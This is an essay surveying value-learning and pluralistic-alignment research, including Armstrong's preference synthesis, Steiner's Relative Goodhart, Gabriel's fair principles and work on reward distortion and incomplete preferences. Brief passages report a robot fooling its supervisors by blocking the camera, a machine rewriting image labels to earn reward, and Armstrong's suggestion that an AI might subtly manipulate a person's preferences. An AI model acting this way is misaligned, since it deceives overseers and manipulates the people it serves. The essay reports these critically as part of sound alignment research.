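At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the machine must work out what they would say if asked about others. Asking can create a new preference, so Armstrong relies on "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that leave the person in an ordinary state of mind and contain no long argument that might persuade them. This reduces the danger of manipulation but doesn't remove it, since the questions about Communist and American reporters were short too. Armstrong also gives less weight to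 answers about very unfamiliar situations, such as what we should do if plants were conscious.

The machine then groups similar preferences and extends them to every possible world. A fear of muggers might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong first wrote that standard machine learning should be able to do this. A reader objected that they valued happy minds but could not tell which physical systems contained one, and that this looked like a very hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do the task. He thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, in which the machine connects the concepts in a person's head with things in the world.

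People's preferences also contradict each other. Armstrong's main solution is to put them on a common scale, weight them and add them up. He expects compromises to emerge from the sum because he thinks preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games. Preferences about one's own identity seem more fragile, so he suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, a formula that stays close to the lowest score, so that doing well on one preference cannot make up for neglecting another.

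The machine then uses the person's meta-preferences to adjust the weights. If a man wants to be more generous, the machine increases the weight of his generous impulses. But meta-preferences do not automatically take priority, so a vague wish to follow some formal code of behaviour need not override his love for a particular person. People may also have preferences about the procedure itself. For example, a philosopher might want it to favour simple principles.

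### Where the arbitrary choices enter

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes, on a conveyor belt. The robot wants each object in the right bin, feels more strongly about rubes, and dislikes seeing objects move along the belt. It also has meta-preferences that it should treat rubes and bleggs alike and that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

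The second meta-preference is strong enough to remove the robot's preferences about the belt. The first makes its preferences about rubes and bleggs more alike but is slightly too weak to make them equal. A small change in one weight would therefore change the final utility function.

Some of the choices come from Armstrong rather than the robot. For example, the robot has no opinion about whether a blegg is better on the belt or elsewhere. Armstrong's procedure settles this by giving the two categories the same average value, which makes some positions on the belt better than the floor. He admits that this conflicts with common sense. The robot might also want to give less weight to preferences that vary with the wording of a question. How much this changes the result depends on how much weight the designer gave the standard procedure.

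Then a purple cube arrives. The robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a rube, or sort purple objects into separate bins between the other two. Each policy is consistent with what the robot wanted when all the objects were red or blue. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how the learning algorithm extends concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

A real person would present far more choices of this kind. Armstrong hopes they won't matter much, because he expects every reasonable version of the procedure to avoid disaster. His main reason is that the procedure includes all the person's preferences. If it combined her views about pain and autonomy so badly that they favored killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would shift the result away from that.

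This protection works only if the machine has interpreted that preference correctly and given it enough weight, so Armstrong adds other checks. Designers could test the procedure in complicated toy environments, or compare its result with a short list of broad requirements. He also thinks that someone like Yudkowsky's Last Judge could be a sensible precaution, especially if an error would do more harm than perfection would do good. He acknowledges that these checks are odd, because the result is supposed to represent what the person wants, and there seems to be nothing but her preferences to check it against. He answers that some of her concerns do not fit the format of partial preferences. For example, she may fear a world that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible to live in.

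Armstrong also expects even a rough approximation of the ideal result to avoid the worst outcomes. If a machine considered ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, we could see at once that most people would hate this, so a highly intelligent machine would see it too. A reader objected that the procedure for constructing the utility function seemed to be separate from the machine, so the machine's intelligence could not show that the procedure was sound. They agreed on the narrower claim that if the ideal procedure captures what people care about, an intelligent machine trying to approximate it should avoid mistakes that any human could recognise. Armstrong said more research was needed both to show that the ideal procedure does capture this and to get a machine to aim at it.

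Even a perfect result might not be good for other people. Armstrong says that if the person is evil, the utility function will be evil too. His agenda does not settle how to combine different people's utility functions, so it alone cannot show that an outcome would be adequate for everyone.

The person may also reject the result just because a machine has told her what she really wants. Armstrong suggests involving her in the construction, and adds that if the utility function seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. One reader asked why the machine should not just let her change the function, and warned that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less. Such manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the agenda, where Armstrong takes great care to stop the machine from influencing the preferences it is supposed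 to learn.

### The cost of keeping human quirks

Armstrong prefers to keep quirks and even some biases in the human preferences given to a machine, whereas many philosophers would tidy those preferences up first. He does so because he is more worried about losing a real value than about treating a bias as one. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, he adds that keeping these quirks and biases should do little harm.

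Armstrong compares a quirk to a government's one-off price control on bread. Bakers would gradually make smaller loaves and sell more cake, or something close to it. Customers would not get quite what they wanted, but the loss would be much smaller than if everyone had carried on as before at the controlled price. The government could make the control effective by regulating the size of loaves, then their quality, then cake, but each new rule would increase the losses. Armstrong thinks quirks resemble the one-off control because they tend to be inconsistent and hard to generalise. He therefore expects a machine to find ways around them, and a more powerful machine to find more.

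He points out that large organisations already do something similar. Most people dislike weighing one life against another, but health services have to do it, and their bureaucracies spare any one person the pain of choosing who gets treatment. Similarly, a machine with the goals of saving as many lives as possible and respecting people's exaggerated fear of terrorism could stage impressive security measures to reassure them, while spending most of its effort on more common causes of death.

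Armstrong calls this "reasoning by weak analogy" and says the question needs further investigation. When a reader worried that a machine able to get around biases could also get around preferences, Armstrong replied that it would also satisfy the preferences. Another reader imagined someone who wanted something sweet but asked for a cucumber by mistake and got one. Armstrong thought a quirk was more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon, which a shop could handle by selling only sweet things and closing for that hour.

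The analogy has an important flaw. The price control is an obstacle imposed from outside on bakers and customers who still want to trade bread, but in Armstrong's utility function a quirk and a genuine value are terms in the same sum. If the machine satisfies the quirk using as few resources as it can, the sum gives it no reason to do more for the genuine value. Some biases are also consistent and very general. A person who cares less about people in distant countries will show that bias in almost every decision about aid, trade or war, and a machine that respected it could do a lot of harm.

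### Goodhart's law without true values

Armstrong's doubts about a true set of values also affect Goodhart's law, which usually compares a proxy, U, with true values, V. Charlie Steiner calls this form absolute Goodhart in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five online posts. It makes value learning look hopeless, because V is a tiny target and strong optimisation makes even a near miss dangerous.

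Steiner argues that people have no V for the machine to get wrong. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to say what she values must choose a model of her. This includes deciding what to do when she says different things on different days, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. One model may imply that a reluctant addict wants heroin, and another that he doesn't, without any disagreement about the facts.

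Steiner's alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares one reasonable model with others. A machine that makes the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values will often make it bad according to others.

Suppose ten models of a woman's taste in food fit what she has eaten so far. Nine rate a strange new dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a machine that averages the ratings will choose that dish over one that all ten models rate 8. Steiner thinks averaging would be right if one model were true and we didn't know which. But if no model is true, he would rather treat the disagreement as a sign that the models no longer describe her preferences well. He would have the machine give more weight to the pessimistic models and keep the world in the range where the models roughly agree.

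Steiner's approach changes what counts as bad behaviour by a value learner. The machine behaves badly if it pushes the world so far from familiar conditions that its models of people's preferences stop agreeing, if it models people in ways they would reject, or if it settles conflicts between the models in ways people would dislike. If someone likes both dancing and sugar, the machine should not conclude that she ought to stay at home eating sugar forever. Steiner also imagines a machine that resolves every apparent tie between human values by choosing whichever option produces more paperclips. Each choice might be defensible, but most people would object to the rule behind them. A good outcome may therefore require that people can accept how a machine makes arbitrary choices, as well as the options it picks.

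An early reader objected that if optimising a proxy is dangerous even when true values exist, their absence should make the problem worse, or at least different. The reader saw Goodhart's law as an impossibility result, and such results are stronger when their assumptions are more favourable. The reader also thought Steiner had shown only that good models of human values would be hard to find, not that none exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against measuring a machine's success by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. He thought the important question was how to describe misalignment without that standard.

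The reader is right that doing without V does not make a machine safe. If U can diverge from V under strong optimisation, two rival models can diverge from each other for the same reasons. But without a single standard to measure the damage by, it is hard to say that the problem gets worse. Steiner's later posts also offer a reason for hope that the absolute version cannot, because people can compare one model with another even though they cannot check a machine's values against an unknown V.

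That comparison requires some way to decide which models are reasonable. A woman carrying an umbrella could be modelled as someone who loves rain and plans hopelessly, but nobody wants the machine to give that model any weight. Steiner would let people's meta-preferences exclude such models, but the machine has to use a model to infer those meta-preferences too. He accepts this circularity and says the result will depend partly on the machine's starting point.

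In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, Steiner describes the goal as landing in a "fuzzy blob of values" that people could reasonably ascribe to us. He finds that several existing approaches fall short of this standard. Human supervision works while people understand what the machine is doing, but in one experiment a robot fooled its supervisors by putting its hand between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to have picked up the ball. Methods that limit a machine's effects on the world do little to stop it from doing harm in familiar circumstances. A machine that imitated human reasoning might do better, but might stop being recognisably human if it became much more powerful. Steiner says the series does not solve the alignment problem.

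Steiner's caution could also rule out futures that others would welcome. He denies that a wonderful world is hidden where the models disagree, and expects the whole idea of human preferences to break down there. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose lives he could not understand, and current models of human preferences might disagree completely about whether such a future was good. A reader of Steiner's last post raised the more practical objection that new technologies will sometimes make every available option unfamiliar. The machine then cannot stay where the models agree, and needs some way to choose among unfamiliar options.

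### Must the result be a utility function?

Steiner credits Armstrong with several of his main ideas, including the suggestion that we can pick something that seems good to us when human preferences leave a question open. Their main difference is that Armstrong's procedure ends with a utility function, while Steiner does not think value learning needs to produce one. Steiner is also more interested in new techniques that could learn the whole structure of models of people than in building imperfect models with existing tools.

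Armstrong knows that human preferences are far from being a utility function. He still wants to use one because he thinks a self-modifying machine is more likely to preserve it than a less orderly set of preferences. He also expects human preferences to become stable in the near future, and would rather choose a stable set deliberately than let an unstable one drift until it settles. The arbitrary choices are therefore more serious, because the machine might keep them permanently. He recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and says accommodating it needs more work.

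One reader of the research agenda accepted the need for a formal way to combine preferences but was not convinced that the result should be a utility function. Some things we want from a machine concern how it makes decisions, such as its willingness to accept correction. Turning these into scores for possible worlds takes several steps, and each could introduce an error.

### When concepts come apart

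Armstrong later focused on the problem of the purple cube. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down in new circumstances. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts sensibly.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a machine learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It gets a reward for the happy pictures. At first, it doesn't matter whether the machine treats the smile or the word as what earns the reward. Later it learns to change the text, and can write "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong then worked, had published a test in which a machine must detect that the two features no longer appear together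 and propose more than one interpretation of its reward.

Armstrong thinks getting a good interpretation of what people want onto the machine's list of possibilities is a bigger challenge than choosing from the list. If the machine is unsure whether people want videos of happy humans or actual happy humans, most of the problem is solved. Someone could tell it which is right, or it could act cautiously and provide some of both.

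There may often be several good ways to extend a value. Armstrong says that legal equality successfully distills some of people's contradictory feelings about fairness, but that starting again from the same feelings might lead to a different ideal. He also sees a fairly direct path from the claim that all men are created equal to votes for women, even though the people who first made that claim did not intend that result. Since he doesn't think human values have a "true essence", he concludes that theory alone cannot show that value learning must succeed or must fail.

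He is optimistic because he thinks most human values have diminishing returns. Many people have no settled view about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth and could defend several answers, but hardly any of those answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. A machine could combine them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores rather than the scores themselves. In Steiner's food example, the logarithms (to base 10) add up to about 5.7 for the strange dish and 9.0 for the ordinary one, so the machine would choose the ordinary dish.

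Adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the original scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill used multiplication to argue that a future with one serious flaw might lose most of its value. A machine that maximised the product would have a strong reason to prevent such flaws, because a score close to zero on any value would greatly reduce the product. So multiplication makes good futures look rare if the scores are random, but it could help a machine that aims for a good future to reach one.

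Filan asked about interpretations that are direct opposites. Everything he has done so far might fit a desire for a high bank balance, but also a desire for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Averaging the two after that point would leave the machine indifferent to his money. Armstrong answered that the machine should ignore sudden reversals unless there was evidence for them, since human values rarely reverse like that and most people would not want theirs to. He called cautious combination a placeholder for a method still to be worked out, and agreed that it cannot handle strictly opposed values. A machine can easily combine a desire for human flourishing with a desire for paperclips, because it can provide both, but not with a desire for extreme suffering.

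Respectable moral views can also be strictly opposed. On the total view, ten trillion people with barely positive lives are far better than nobody, but on a critical-level view they can be worse. Both views assign a high value to a hundred billion very happy people, so a machine that took both into account could find a future that is very good on both. A machine that arbitrarily chose the total view might create the ten trillion people instead.

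## The view that fair agreement should replace a single target

Even if a machine finds a future that is very good on both the total view and a critical-level view, someone had to decide that only those two views count. An environmentalist who thinks humanity should never settle another planet may ask who gave that person the right to decide. Armstrong's procedure doesn't settle her question, because it starts from one person's preferences. Some writers think her question should come first. They would look for principles or procedures that people with different values can accept, rather than for the right set of values.

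### Why not build in the true morality?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes two aims. Minimalist alignment ties a machine to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment gives it the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Armstrong's adequate outcomes are close to the minimalist aim. Gabriel thinks we may eventually need more than minimalist alignment, because a safe and reliable machine could still fall far short of what is best.

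Gabriel nevertheless advises against looking for the true moral theory and programming it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth, since the main Western ones all either have implications that are hard to accept or leave too much undecided. Even if a team of engineers became certain, and were right, that the total view of population is true, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Gabriel follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, whatever evidence and arguments they share. Engineers who built their theory into a powerful machine would be imposing it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks this could lead to domination.

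This argument works even if there is a unique target. A moral realist could believe that one set of values is correct and still think that nobody may force it on the world.

Gabriel wants principles that people can endorse for different reasons, a kind of agreement Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic nurse and an atheist engineer might agree that a hospital's AI must never deceive patients, the nurse because she thinks lying is a sin and the engineer because he thinks patients will stop using a system that lies to them.

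Gabriel also warns against leaving these questions until the engineering is finished. A reinforcement learning system is trained to maximise its total reward, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise total happiness. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do. How engineers build a system could therefore limit which principles people can choose for it.

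### Three ways to find fair principles

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles and has doubts about each. One is to start from what people already agree on, especially human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But agreement is widest on rights not to be harmed, which rarely give a machine guidance on what to do. Rights to food, housing or health care would give more guidance but have less support. A review of 84 documents on ethical principles for AI by Jobin and colleagues (2019) also found convergence, on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents disagreed about what these words meant, companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

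Another way to reach fair agreement is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and would probably want humans to keep some control. They might also insist that AI do the most for the people who are worst off. But he expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that helps to run a country's schools, and nobody yet knows which kinds of advanced AI there will be.

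The third way is to combine people's views by adding up their preferences or by voting. Social choice theory studies how to do this, and many of its results are discouraging. Suppose three members of a board are deciding what their clinic's AI should do when a patient has bad test results. It could tell the patient at once, ask her first how much she wants to know, or wait for a doctor.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
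|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tell | Ask | Wait |
| Ben | Ask | Wait | Tell |
| Carla | Wait | Tell | Ask |

By two votes to one, the board prefers telling to asking, asking to waiting, and waiting to telling. If it votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the order of the votes decides the result, much as the order of the questions affected people's answers about Communist reporters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Any rule that builds a consistent group ranking from individual rankings violates at least one condition that seems very mild.

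Gabriel accepts that no perfect system exists. He still sees a role for voting and public discussion, because people who helped choose a rule have a reason to treat it as binding, even if they preferred another.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise four assumptions that are common in AI research:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
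- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They object to the first partly because human mistakes are not random. They suggest treating many biases as sensible ways of coping with limited time and attention. A machine that assumed this would have a reason to reject the theory that a woman carrying an umbrella loves rain and is very bad at planning.

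They also think a utility function leaves out too much. It cannot represent the gaps that experiments have found in people's preferences. Even when someone has a preference, she has usually formed it from values such as honesty or health, and a bare ranking doesn't record her reasons. This is also why they reject the second assumption. In their view, a rational agent need not be able to rank everything, and expected utility theory cannot determine which preferences are worth having.

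Their case against satisfying one person's preferences is that these may be harmful, incomplete or in the process of changing. (A later section deals with change.)

The usual theoretical argument for combining many people's preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone, including the machine, maximises expected utility, and that people share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

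U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't apply to people whose preferences have gaps. It also doesn't provide the weights, and choosing them requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. Most users might say they would enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show that they think it would be right to build one.

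On this view, an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, for example, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. If the nurse with a sick father asked the assistant about the job in another city, it would help her understand both options without pretending to know which was better. It would not assume that she wanted the same things at work and at home. It would let her values develop without manipulating her, and it would refuse to harm other people for her.

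According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do something like this without describing it that way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually say which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would like for themselves.

The proposal suits a world with many AI systems, each doing a limited job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want such a world and argue against building a single machine to optimise everyone's preferences. They say this machine would have to do impossible calculations and would concentrate enormous power, and that no developer would have an incentive to make it impartial. If someone did build a machine to steer the whole future, telling it to follow the norms of its role would give it little guidance, because its role would cover almost everything people disagree about.

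### One question answered in three ways

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a single language model could serve people with different values. Suppose a man asks the model, "My father can't live alone any more. Should I take him in?"

A model with Overton pluralism gives him the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Its answer might be that many people see this as a duty, others think professional care is kinder to both of them, and others would leave the decision to his father.

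Steerable pluralism means the model can faithfully answer from a particular perspective when asked. If the man wants a Confucian view, the model explains what he owes his father as a son.

Distributional pluralism means the model's answers vary as a population's do. If 60% of people in a country would answer yes to a question, the model answers yes about 60 times in 100. That is useful to someone testing a survey but not to an individual user, who might get a different answer by asking again.

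Each kind of pluralism requires someone to make a choice. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision could give a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. Someone must limit which perspectives a steerable model will adopt, and the model may reduce a culture to a stereotype. Someone must also choose the population a distributional model imitates, and the model will repeat that population's prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues recognise these problems and say different kinds suit different uses.

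They also tested whether training a model to be helpful and safe makes it less representative of people. They compared how models and people answered opinion surveys, using a measure that is 0 when the proportions giving each answer are identical and rises as they diverge. Google's Gemma model scored 0.36 against American answers before this training and 0.52 after it. For comparison, the American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart. Nearly all the models they tested moved further from people, though a version of GPT-3 moved closer on a personality test. The test covered only a few model families, all from 2024 or earlier.

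Later work has tried to build the three kinds of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system that used one model to summarise the answers of several others, each representing a community. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present the range of views. For steerable pluralism, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that adapt a model to a user or group using a small amount of information.

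### How much people vary

A model can learn that people disagree only if its training data shows the disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, wrote 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and showed each participant 20 of them. Participants chose among four replies to each request. One was an ordinary reply from a Meta model, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

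The main analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional or religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Participants in every country varied widely on both, though the most common position was near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that included only 41% of people's scores.

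The 41% figure is rough. Each person's scores came from at most about 14 choices, so some of the variation between people is probably chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary model's reply. Another model labelled the values expressed in the 21 models' replies, and its labels matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time. The replies leaned in the same direction in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some models' replies moved towards traditional values.

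The study's most useful finding is that the usual way of collecting preferences can limit which ones people can express, before anyone combines them. Developers typically ask a model for several replies and have people choose among them. Only 15% of the sets of four replies produced this way included one that expressed traditional values. A user who wants a religious answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" cannot show this if all four replies are secular. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four replies representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they have published.

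### What a single reward can lose

Developers commonly fit one reward function to comparisons made by many different users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can be for users on average.

Suppose a chatbot can send bereaved users either a religious reply or a secular one, and each user gives each reply a value between 0 and 1.

| | Religious reply | Secular reply |
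|---|---|---|
| 40% of users | 1 | 0 |
| 60% of users | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The religious reply is better on average. But in the model that Gölz and colleagues use, in which people usually but not always choose the reply they value more, the secular reply can win 53% of the comparisons. A single reward function fitted to those comparisons would favour the secular reply, because the comparisons record which reply people chose but very little about how much they cared. Users would then get a quarter less value on average than they could have had.

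The study calls the best achievable average divided by the actual average the method's distortion, which is 0.64 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.33, in this example. It then calculates the worst case over all possible groups of users. The answer depends on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, the value used for the 53% above, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first more than 99% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

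(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

The bound is about 2.5 when β is 5, so no method can guarantee users more than about 40% of the best possible average. It gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always chooses the reply she slightly prefers makes the same choices as someone who cannot bear the other one.

For large β, the standard method of fitting one reward is at least about twice as bad in the worst case. It can be far worse when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, stays near the theoretical limit. It searches for a reply, or a random mixture of replies, that no alternative beats on average. For the clinic's board, that would mean choosing each of the three policies a third of the time. For the bereaved users, Nash learning would still choose the secular reply, because that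 reply wins most of the comparisons.

These results are mathematical worst cases and don't measure how much real users lose. They also assume that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, which many defenders of plural values would deny.

The chatbot could avoid most of the problem by learning which users want which reply. The average would then be 0.88, higher than either reply could achieve alone. Nobody has to decide whether religious or secular comfort is better, because the reply one user gets does not affect other users. A decision about whether to settle other planets cannot be made separately for each person.

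### Putting the chosen values in writing

Developers also write down the values they want a model to follow. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, revises them and then trains on the revisions. A variant called collective constitutional AI draws the principles from members of the public. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see these methods as steps in the right direction, because they make clear that the system is following norms for good assistance and not just satisfying preferences. People can also object to a written principle more easily than to a pattern in 200,000 comparisons.

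However, people can agree on a text and still disagree about what it means. Those who agree that an AI should be "fair" may disagree about whether this means unbiased decisions or an equal share of the benefits. It is also hard to tell whether a model is following the text. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's own values when they make decisions for it. In one domain, models made about equally accurate final decisions even though their reasoning differed greatly in how well it matched the organisation's values. Checking only a model's decisions would not have revealed which values it was using.

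### The choices inside a procedure

Großmann finds a later version of the fair-process view (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) more plausible than the idea of a single correct set of values. But he says it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

Suppose three villages depend on a river, and an AI system must choose between two plans for sharing the water. The first gives the villages benefits of 9, 9 and 1, and the second gives each of them 5. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining such numbers, from taking the average to considering only whoever is worst off. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, falls between those extremes.

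| Rule | First plan | Second plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.3 | 5 | First |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 5 | Second |
| Worst-off village | 1 | 5 | Second |

The veil of ignorance doesn't settle which rule to use. Harsanyi thought that someone who was equally likely to be anyone would want the highest average, and would therefore choose the first plan. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil might insist on the greatest benefit to the worst off, which favours the second. They reach different answers because they make different assumptions about how people would treat the risk of ending up in the third village.

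A procedure must also specify who takes part. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns from people's moral views should include those of sociopaths and fundamentalists, and whether the interests of animals and future people should count. A vote cannot settle who takes part, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

The proponents' best reply is that people can often agree on a procedure when they cannot agree on its results. Supporters and critics of the total view may never agree about the value of ten trillion barely happy people, but both might accept that nobody should have two votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that agreeing on norms for AI systems will be much easier than agreeing on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right for many practical questions. Agreeing on a procedure doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since several fair procedures may lead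 to different futures. But a villager who loses under a rule she helped to choose has less to complain about than one who loses because of a programmer's default.

### Fair agreements with bad results

People can agree fairly on something terrible. If everyone alive in a slave-owning society had voted on the principles for a powerful machine, they might have kept slavery. Gabriel says that we may be making errors just as serious, that the process must be able to cope with widespread moral error, and that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. He doesn't explain how to design such a process. One obvious precaution is to keep every agreement open to revision, but that helps only if the people who can revise it come to see the error while the victims are still there to benefit.

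As a stronger safeguard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should have to justify a system's standards to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Slaves could reasonably reject slavery even if they were outvoted or some had come to accept it. But the safeguard depends on a judgment about what is reasonable, and people with different values will judge that differently. It also does little for pigs unless someone speaks for them, because pigs cannot reject anything.

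People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that AI systems could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, which would also spare people from negotiating constantly. This brings back some of the difficulties of CEV, because the machine has to predict the outcome of an imaginary discussion, and that outcome may depend on who speaks first or who has the least to lose by walking away. The task is easier than Yudkowsky's if the discussion concerns only how a delivery robot should behave on a crowded pavement.

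They add that each group can use its own AI where that AI hardly affects anyone else. Where it does affect others, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. But a treaty that only banned torture and war might be fair and win everyone's consent, yet still allow the future of happiness machines, which some of its signatories would consider almost worthless. A later section discusses whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a good long-run future.

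## Judging outcomes when preferences are vague

The signatories of such a treaty may disagree about the future of happiness machines because they hold different values, but one woman could be just as divided about it. Suppose she cares about pleasure, achievement and friendship but has never settled how much weight to give each. Several complete utility functions then fit her settled judgments equally well, and each is an admissible valuation.

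Suppose she has three. Each includes all three goods, but one gives extra weight to pleasure, another to achievement and the third to friendship. Assume for now that a score of 60 means the same on all three. The table gives invented scores for today's world and three possible futures. A is a leisurely future full of close friendships, B is a future of hard work and great discoveries, and D is the future of happiness machines.

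| Outcome | Pleasure valuation | Achievement valuation | Friendship valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| D | 95 | 10 | 5 |

One outcome is definitely better than another if it is better according to every admissible valuation. A and B are each definitely better than today. They are unranked against each other, meaning neither is definitely better, because B scores higher on the achievement valuation and A scores higher on the other two. D and today are also unranked, because D is far better on the pleasure valuation and much worse on the rest. A machine that brought about A or B would improve the woman's world according to every admissible valuation, even though she has given it no unique target.

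Decision theorists often represent gaps in preferences with sets of utility functions. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls this the dominant tradition, and *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes earlier work in which a gap appears wherever the functions in the set lead to different decisions.

The test does not use majority rule. D is worse than today on two of the three valuations, but that count means little because someone could change it by splitting the pleasure valuation into a hundred slightly different versions. Adding compromises between the three valuations doesn't change the result either, because if A is better than today on all three, it is also better on any weighted average of them.

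The verdicts depend on how extreme a valuation can be and still be admissible. If the pleasure valuation were excluded, D would be definitely worse than today. If every conceivable utility function were admissible, nothing would be definitely better than anything else. Someone has to decide which valuations to admit, and the right cutoff may be as vague as the woman's preferences.

### A slightly better A

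Neither A nor B is better, but they are not equally good either. Philosophers show this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose everyone in A gets slightly better coffee, which raises A's scores to 91, 61 and 71, and call the result A+. A+ is definitely better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But A+ scores only 61 on the achievement valuation, where B scores 90, so A+ and B are still unranked.

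Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* traces the small-improvement argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. In a well-known example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and the details are filled in so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the career in philosophy.

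The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the same test in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) to distinguish indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If she can save only one of the two from a fire, she may grab the album without preferring it to the egg. So people's preferences may be incomplete even though they make choices in the end, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions as a common defence of complete preferences.

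Raleigh thinks the small-improvement argument proves less than its defenders believe. It assumes that if A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then A+ is better than B. A person who is sure that everything can be ranked could instead conclude that A and B are equally good, because neither is better, and that the assumption is therefore false. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggests that most people violate the assumption in hard cases. He also cites Donald Regan, who held that a fully rational person would never make this combination of judgments and would say only that she was unsure how the options compared.

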